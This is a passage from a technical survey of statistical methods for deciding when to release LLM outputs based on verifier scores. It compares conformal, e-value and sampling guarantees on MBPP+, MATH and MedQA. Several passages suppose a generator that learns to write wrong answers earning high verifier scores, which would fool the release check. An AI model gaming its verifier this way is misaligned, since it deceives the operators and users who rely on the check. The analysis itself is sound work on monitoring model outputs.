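The most complete repair keeps the evidence but sets its threshold from failed runs. The engineer records the highest evidence at any step of each failed run, then applies the whole-run rule to these maxima. The quantile threshold of Sadhuka and colleagues works the same way, with successful and failed runs swapped.

The whole-run rule restores the guarantee under any dependence within a run, and on MBPP+ it would also have sped up releases. Among the 30 infeasible runs in the final evaluation, only Mbpp/74 reached evidence of 5, and it ended at 5.47. If these runs had been used for calibration, the rule at α = 5% would have set the threshold at 5.47 instead of 20. A run would then have needed four perfect scores instead of seven for a release. The rule would have released on 114 to 119 of the 148 feasible tasks, up from 110. Checking its false-release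 rate would require new infeasible tasks.

In the invented workload, calibration has the opposite effect. Stuck runs reach evidence of about 85 after ten steps, which is also the maximum for a correct program. With enough calibration runs, the threshold at α = 5% would be 85, and the rule would always abstain because no run can exceed that. Abstaining is right here because the verifier gives 12% of infeasible tasks the same scores as the best feasible ones.

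The price is a set of failed runs that are exchangeable with the live ones. The average guarantee at α = 5% needs 19. For a guarantee that holds with confidence 1 − δ for the particular calibration set, Sadhuka and colleagues require at least

log δ / log(1 − α)

runs, and with fewer their threshold is infinite. For α = δ = 5%, the minimum is 59, the same as the number of infeasible tasks needed to confirm the failure pool's false-release rate. An engineer who has enough failed runs to test the pool properly could therefore use them for calibration instead.

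The failure pool keeps its advantage only when the live tasks differ from the calibration tasks. The engineer cannot test the dominance condition on the live tasks without labels from them.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

An engineer who has no whole runs to calibrate on can average the factors instead. Vovk and Wang showed that averaging is valid under any dependence, so each p-value only has to be valid at its own step, not conditional on the history.

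With Cho and Sun's betting function, averaging never leads to a release, because the average of ten factors cannot exceed 1.56, the largest possible factor, which comes from a perfect score. Using a different formula would not help, because *The only admissible way of merging e-values* (2024) proves that no valid method can improve on weighted averages when the dependence is unknown.

The all-or-nothing bet, with its factor of 6.84 for a perfect score, does allow releases at loose targets. Over a fixed horizon of ten steps, eight perfect scores bring the average factor to 5.47, above the threshold of 5 for α = 20%. The rule can release at the eighth perfect score without waiting for step 10, because later factors cannot reduce the total.

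If candidates on infeasible tasks get perfect scores at most 14.6% of the time on average, the expected number in ten steps is at most 1.46. The chance of eight or more is then at most 1.46/8, or 18.3%. The rule's justification depends only on the average frequency of perfect scores, which Cho and Sun's pooled check estimates. The number of steps must stay fixed, since extending a promising run would give it more chances to reach eight.

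Combining the p-values directly is no better. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) notes that p-values are harder to merge than e-values when they are dependent, but easier when they are independent. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) compares several rules for dependent p-values, including a standard one that doubles their average. That rule turns ten p-values of 0.146 into 0.292. *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Vovk, Wang and Wang, 2020) improves on some classic rules, but no rule that is valid under every dependence can bring ten copies of 0.146 below 0.146, because the scores might always repeat, in which case the last nine add no information.

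Without an assumption about how scores depend on the history, ten perfect scores on MBPP+ cannot support a target below 14.6%. Cho and Sun's rule releases after six perfect scores at a target of 10% and after seven at 5%. The difference comes entirely from the dominance condition, which assumes that a wrong program is no more likely to get a perfect score after six perfect scores than before the first.

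## Updating thresholds from answers checked in deployment

The failure pool needs no labels after deployment, but its guarantee rests on an assumption that nobody can test on live tasks without labels. Checking some live answers lets an operator replace part of that assumption with evidence. For example, fresh labels would distinguish the two companies described earlier, which have identical programs and scores but different error rates. The benefit of these labels depends on which answers the operator checks, how soon the results arrive, and which error the method bounds.

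### Adaptive conformal inference

The simplest method comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. They designed it for prediction sets, which list the plausible answers to a question and make an error when they leave out the right one. Ordinary conformal prediction builds every set at the same error level α. Adaptive conformal inference uses a working level αₜ and updates it after each round:

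αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the values in their stock-market experiment, an error lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and a correct set raises it by 0.0005. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) identifies the update as online gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts a parameter slightly after each observation.

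The guarantee holds for any sequence of data:

|average error over T rounds − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof only has to track the working level. If the level falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so the level rises. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Because each error lowers it by a known amount and each success raises it by a known amount, the average error must approach the target in the long run. With the values above and a starting level of 10%, the average error can differ from the target by up to 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and up to 1.8 after 10,000.

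Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility. With a fixed level, coverage fell well below 90% in some periods, such as during the 2008 financial crisis for Fannie Mae. The adaptive version stayed close to 90% over two-year windows. Their main comparison used four stocks on which the fixed level clearly failed, but the adaptive version also did well on the other eight they examined.

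The same update can control a release threshold. Releasing a wrong output raises the threshold by γ(1 − α), and every other round lowers it by γα, though never below 0. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold starts at τ₁, then after T rounds the share of all rounds that ended in a wrong release exceeds α by at most (1 + γ − τ₁)/(γT). The operator needs labels only for released outputs, because an abstention cannot be a wrong release.

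This average can hide a bad stretch. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.5 and the first 1,000 tasks are easy, so the rule releases no wrong programs and the threshold falls to 0. If the generator then starts writing wrong programs with perfect scores, the rule releases 223 of them in a row before the threshold passes 1. If no more errors follow, the average is back at 10% by round 2,230. A step size ten times larger would stop the run after 23 errors, but each error would then raise the threshold by 0.045, so the rule would swing between strict and lax.

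An uninformative rule can also meet the target. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a baseline that deliberately ignores the data. For 90% coverage, it outputs the set of all answers nine times out of ten and the empty set otherwise. The release threshold in the example can end up in a similar cycle. If the wrong programs with perfect scores keep coming, the system repeatedly abstains nine times and then releases a wrong program. Its error rate over all tasks is 10%, even though every program it releases is wrong.

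*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that a guarantee for each point in time always requires some assumption about the data. Gibbs and Candès gave a guarantee for shorter periods, but only when the size of the shift is known, the data come from a hidden Markov model, and the prediction model is fixed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes these conditions and lets the method adapt when the speed of the shift changes.

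### Recalibrating probabilities online

Labels can also keep a score usable as a probability. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) starts from Platt scaling, which replaces a score p with σ(a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b), and updates a and b after every label. The updates track drift, but even the best a and b can leave the scores miscalibrated. An adversary can also keep any deterministic forecaster miscalibrated by making the outcome 1 exactly when the forecast is at most 0.5. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed that randomising between forecasts solves this problem for every sequence, but without information about the individual case, such a method predicts roughly the average outcome, like the constant verifier described at the start. Gupta and Ramdas therefore group cases by their Platt-scaled score and randomise within each group. With ten groups and T labels, their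 bound on the expected calibration error is 0.05 + 20/√T, which is 0.25 after 10,000 labels and 0.07 after a million. A simpler variant, which forecasts the average past outcome in each group, had the lowest calibration error in their experiments but has no such guarantee. Both methods need a label in every round, and their calibration is only on average over the stream.

### Selective Strong Verification

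Kiyani and colleagues use an algorithm called Selective Strong Verification to reduce the number of labels. It builds on their two-threshold policy described at the start, in which the system accepts high-scoring outputs, rejects low-scoring ones and runs a more resource-intensive check on the rest. The algorithm adjusts both thresholds as check results arrive. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and need not be calibrated.

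In the accept and reject regions, the system also checks a small random share of outputs and follows the result of each check. Without these checks, if the generator learned to write wrong answers that score above the upper threshold, the system would accept them all, receive no labels, and have no basis for moving the threshold.

The upper threshold moves only when a check finds a wrong output. The change is

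(η/q) × (1 − α) if the output was in the accept region, and −(η/q) × α otherwise,

where η is the step size, α is the permitted share of wrong outputs accepted without a check, and q is the probability with which the system checks outputs in that region. Dividing by q compensates for the missing labels. If the system checks one accepted output in ten, each error it finds has to stand for ten. The lower threshold follows a mirror-image rule, with a target β for the share of correct outputs that the system rejects without a check.

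With this weighting, a single error can move a threshold a long way. With η = 0.05, α = 5% and q = 0.1, one error found in the accept region raises the upper threshold by 0.475, almost half of the score range. A wrong output in the middle region, where q is 1, lowers it by only 0.0025, so it would take 190 of them to undo the increase. A smaller step size makes the thresholds steadier but slows their response.

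The guarantee makes no assumption about the tasks, the generator or the cheap score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong outputs that the system accepts without a check is at most α plus

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 log(4/δ)/(qN)) + log(4/δ)/(3qN),

where N is the number of wrong outputs the generator has produced and q is now the smallest checking probability. The table evaluates this slack for q = 0.1, η = 0.05 and δ = 5%.

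| Wrong outputs so far | Total outputs if 20% are wrong | Slack | Bound for α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.35 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 0.03 | 8% |

Most of the slack comes from checking only a sample. If a label arrived after every decision, only the first term would remain, and it would be about 0.02 after 1,000 wrong outputs.

Kiyani and colleagues' theorem covers one horizon fixed in advance, although they describe the control as uniform over time. An operator therefore cannot use the theorem to justify stopping at a favourable moment. The proof also treats N as fixed. In a loop that retries after each rejection, N depends on the random checks, and allowing for this would loosen the bound somewhat.

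The bound applies to the false-release rate, where a false release is the release of a wrong output, so it does not by itself limit the selective error, which is the fraction of released outputs that are wrong.

The first experiment used MATH problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions one at a time until the system accepted one or the budget ran out. DeepSeek-Chat scored the solutions, and GPT-4o checked answers against the reference solution. On the hardest problems, checking every solution gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks per problem, while the algorithm reached 60% with 2 checks. The reduction in checks was larger on easier problems, where DeepSeek-Chat's scores separated right from wrong solutions more clearly. The scores had an AUC of 0.88 on the easiest set and 0.74 on the hardest.

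The second experiment used 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, which the model filled in one digit at a time. The resource-intensive check compared each digit with the puzzle's unique solution.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Check every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| α = β = 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| α = β = 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| α = β = 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| α = β = 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
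| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 |

At the 1% target, the algorithm lost about one percentage point of accuracy and saved 46% of the checks. In the runs that Kiyani and colleagues report in detail, its error rates also ended much closer to their targets than the bound requires. For example, they ended at 5.3% and 4.7% for targets of 5% on the easiest MATH problems. However, the step sizes and starting thresholds differed between datasets and targets, and the paper does not give the checking probabilities. An operator would have to choose all of these without knowing which values will work on the coming tasks.

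### Evidence for each threshold in one deployment

Khosravi and Huo aim for a stricter guarantee that covers the selective error of a single deployment at every moment. In their hospital example, a contract requires that at most 5% of released answers fail a rule-based check. A guarantee on the long-run average would not rule out an early cluster of failures, which would breach the contract.

Their method, Conformal Selective Acting, keeps a separate e-process for each of 15 candidate thresholds. For a threshold c, each round produces an increment x:

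- 1 − α if the output scores at least c and is wrong
- −α if the output scores at least c and is correct
- 0 if the output scores below c

The evidence for threshold c starts at 1. Each round multiplies it by 1 − λx, where x is that round's increment and λ is the size of the bet. Threshold c is unsafe if at least a fraction α of the outputs it would release are wrong. In that case the expected value of x is zero or positive, so the evidence cannot grow on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever becomes large.

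The bet is minus the average of the earlier increments, divided by (1 − α)² and limited to between 0 and 1/(2(1 − α)). At α = 20%, if every output so far has been correct, the bet is 0.2/0.64, or 0.31. Another correct output multiplies the evidence by 1.06, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.75, so it takes almost five correct outputs to make up for one error. If the threshold has done worse than the target so far, the bet is zero and the evidence does not change.

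With δ = 10% divided among 15 thresholds, the evidence for a threshold must reach 150 to certify it. The system uses the loosest certified threshold, and abstains if there is none. The table shows how many outputs above a threshold must be correct in a row before the threshold is certified. The last column gives the number for a binomial certificate, which uses the same correction for 15 thresholds but allows only one look at the data.

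| Target α | Adaptive bet | Largest permitted bet | Binomial certificate, one look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 80 | 43 | 23 |
| 10% | About 410 | 93 | 48 |
| 5% | About 1,800 | 193 | 98 |

The adaptive bet is far too small at strict targets. Khosravi and Huo prove that the waiting time grows at the best possible rate as a threshold's error rate approaches the target, but the wait can still be longer than optimal by a large constant factor. An operator with a 5% target should consider a larger bet. The e-process remains valid as long as the operator fixes the bet before seeing the outcomes.

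The final guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the selective error is at most α plus an allowance for drift and a statistical term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of releases. The theorem does not give the constants, but if the main one were 1, the statistical term would be about 20 percentage points after 100 releases and 2 after 10,000. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee a 5% cap on errors in the hospital's first hundred answers.

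### Which rounds need a label

The evidence for each threshold uses only the outputs that threshold would release, but the system also needs labels on outputs it withholds. The standard algorithm therefore checks the answer in every round, even when it abstains. If it received labels only for released outputs, it could never certify a threshold looser than its current one, and a system that started without a certified threshold would never release anything.

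If the hospital can run a quick deterministic check on every answer, it can do so before release and withhold the answers that fail. Every released answer would then pass the check, and the hospital would need no statistics. In one of Khosravi and Huo's experiments, the check took 59 microseconds, while generating an answer took about 17 seconds. But that check compared the answer with a known reference solution, which a deployed system does not have. Their method is therefore useful mainly when the label arrives only after the release decision, for example because it depends on a later review or outcome.

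When checks are expensive, Khosravi and Huo propose labelling a random share of all rounds and weighting each label by the inverse of that share. On MATH problems with a target of 40%, the first certificate came after an average of 70 rounds with full labelling and 705 rounds with 10% labelling, so both required about 70 labels. But with 10% labelling, the number of runs with a violation rose from 1 in 20 to 6 in 20, and the release rate fell from 93% to 47%. Six runs with violations out of 20 do not refute the theorem, which permits failures in 20% of runs and some slack in the others.

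### Assumptions about the model and the check

The system must update the model and the score only between rounds. The operator can enforce this through engineering.

The method also assumes that a stricter threshold never has a higher error rate than a looser one. Khosravi and Huo satisfy this assumption by calibrating the score once on held-out data. If later training makes the model confidently wrong, the old calibration no longer ensures that the assumption holds, and the errors may concentrate among the highest scores.

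The assumption about drift is harder to defend. Strong evidence for a threshold shows that it was safe in at least one round so far, but it may have become unsafe since. The standard version never withdraws a certificate, so it assumes that the loosest safe threshold never becomes stricter. A second version discards all certificates at preset times and takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds to issue new ones. It makes the same assumption between resets.

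In a live test on MATH problems, the loosest safe threshold became stricter after three of seven model updates. Khosravi and Huo estimate the total deterioration at 0.40 in units of error rate and consider this acceptable because it is bounded. But their theorem adds an allowance for this drift to the target error rate. With a 40% target and no resets, it would guarantee only that the error rate is at most 80%, plus any statistical slack. Each estimate comes from only 100 problems, so part of the measured drift may be noise.

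Finally, the method assumes the check is always correct. Khosravi and Huo tested random mistakes by flipping up to 20% of the labels, and the error rate stayed below its target. But random flips make a good threshold look worse than it is. If 10% of outputs are wrong, flipping 20% of the labels makes 26% appear wrong, so the rule becomes stricter. A check that misses half of all errors would make only 5% of the same outputs appear wrong, and the rule would become too lax.

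### Benchmarks, live training and refusals

Khosravi and Huo compared ten methods on eight benchmarks covering medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. Their main results cover one target per benchmark, between 5% and 25%. At these targets, their method released 29% to 72% of answers and had no violations in ten runs per benchmark. Adaptive conformal inference had violations in every run. On MedQA, where the target was 20%, it released 75% of answers, and 23% of those were wrong. Only 17% of all questions ended in a wrong release, and adaptive conformal inference controls this kind of average.

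The benchmark streams contained no drift. Each consisted of 30 shuffled passes through the same questions and answers, so 1,018 MedQA questions became more than 30,000 rounds. A hospital would need that many labelled questions to give the method as much evidence. The experiments also excluded violations during the first 500 releases, although the motivating contract is about early failures. On MedQA, shortening this period to 100 releases still produced no violations.

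In the live tests, the model trained on its own verified answers about every 100 questions. The tests covered five combinations of model and benchmark, with 10,300 generated answers in total and main targets from 15% to 40%. At these targets, the method released 52% to 91% of answers, with no reported violations in 100 runs. The evaluation then replayed each stream in shuffled order, which mixed answers from before and after the updates and removed most of the drift created by the live training.

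In the main benchmark comparison, a violation means an error above the target, but in the live MATH test it means an error above the target plus the theorem's slack. The method's running error in the MATH test therefore reached 57.7% in at least one run, against a target of 40%, without counting as a violation. Five of the six methods that did have violations had lower peak errors. An average over all problems can also hide large differences between them. On the hardest MATH problems, the method released only 6% of answers, but about half of those were wrong.

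The paper's results contradict its abstract, which states that Conformal Selective Acting is the only method tested with "both pathwise validity and non-refusing deployment on every cell". In 16 tests with reordered data, the method had no violations but released nothing in 9. Three established methods for fixed calibration sets released nothing in 8, 9 and 10. Across the eight benchmarks and six targets, Conformal Selective Acting released nothing in 15 of 48 combinations, including all four medical benchmarks at 5%, the hospital's own limit.

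Refusing can be the right decision, since some of these tasks may have no safe threshold, but an operator needs to know about the refusals before choosing the method. The method released something in only seven of the 16 tests, so the evidence for "no violations" comes from those seven.

The 16 tests are less adversarial than their name suggests. Three used an ordinary random order, and the others rearranged the questions by score, for example from easy to hard. Reordering changes when high and low scores arrive, but an answer with a given score is about as likely to be wrong late in the stream as early. A generator that learns to earn high scores with wrong answers would instead make high-scoring answers more likely to be wrong as the stream goes on.

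### Errors among all tasks and among releases

In 2024, Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro developed a method for active, anytime-valid risk control, which also builds e-processes from labels. According to Khosravi and Huo, it bounds the error rate over all rounds and counts abstentions as rounds without an error, so the selective error (the error rate among released outputs) can be much higher. When Khosravi and Huo adapted the method to release decisions on simulated data with a 10% target, wrong releases made up 4.2% of all rounds but 14.7% of releases, which is consistent with the system releasing about 29% of outputs. On MedQA, the two rates were 12.8% and 20.6%.

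A bound over all rounds can still suit an operator who pays for each wrong release and so cares how many occur per 1,000 tasks.

### Sampling the recent past

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) uses labels to bound the current error rate without modelling how it changes. The system draws a uniform random sample from a window of recent cases, labels it, and computes an upper confidence bound on the average loss in that window. If the bound exceeds a limit, the system abstains or hands cases to a person, and may then retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

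The proof relies on the random sampling and on losses between 0 and 1, so the bound holds under any drift. The paper tests the method on image classifiers and synthetic data, but the proof does not depend on the type of model. If the window contains only released answers, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, the bound applies to the selective error.

The number of labels needed depends on how often the operator checks the error rate. As with the binomial certificates for fixed samples, bounding the error rate at 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 labeled answers, all of them correct. If the operator wants 100 such bounds to hold together with 95% confidence and divides the 5% chance of failure equally among them, each check takes at least 149. The labels also have to arrive promptly, because a bound on last month's answers does not cover this month's if the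 model has changed.

### Labels, delay and the error bounded

| Method | Outputs that need labels | When the labels must arrive | Error the guarantee bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference, as a release rule | Every released output | After release; a delay lets bad stretches run longer | Wrong releases as a share of all tasks, in the long run |
| Selective Strong Verification | All outputs with middling scores and a random sample of the rest | Before the system acts on a checked output | Wrong outputs accepted without a check, as a share of all wrong outputs |
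| Conformal Selective Acting | Every output, including withheld ones, or a random sample of all | After the decision; a delay postpones certification | Wrong outputs as a share of releases, at every moment, if drift is bounded |
| Sampling a recent window | A random sample from the window | While the window still resembles the present | Average loss in the window |

These differences matter most when labels are scarce. Suppose a system handles 10,000 tasks a month, 2,000 of its outputs are wrong, and reviewers can label 500. With the settings used above, Selective Strong Verification would have a slack of about 24 percentage points after one month, and the reviewers could not keep up if more than a few hundred outputs had middling scores. With Conformal Selective Acting, reviewers could label a random 5% of rounds, but at a 5% target even a threshold with no observed errors would probably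 remain uncertified for months.

If the reviewers instead label 500 of the month's released outputs at random and find 10 errors, the exact binomial bound puts the selective error for that month at no more than about 3.4%, with 95% confidence. The bound requires no assumption about the scores, the generator or drift within the month. However, it comes too late to prevent that month's errors, and applying it to next month's releases assumes that the error rate will not rise.
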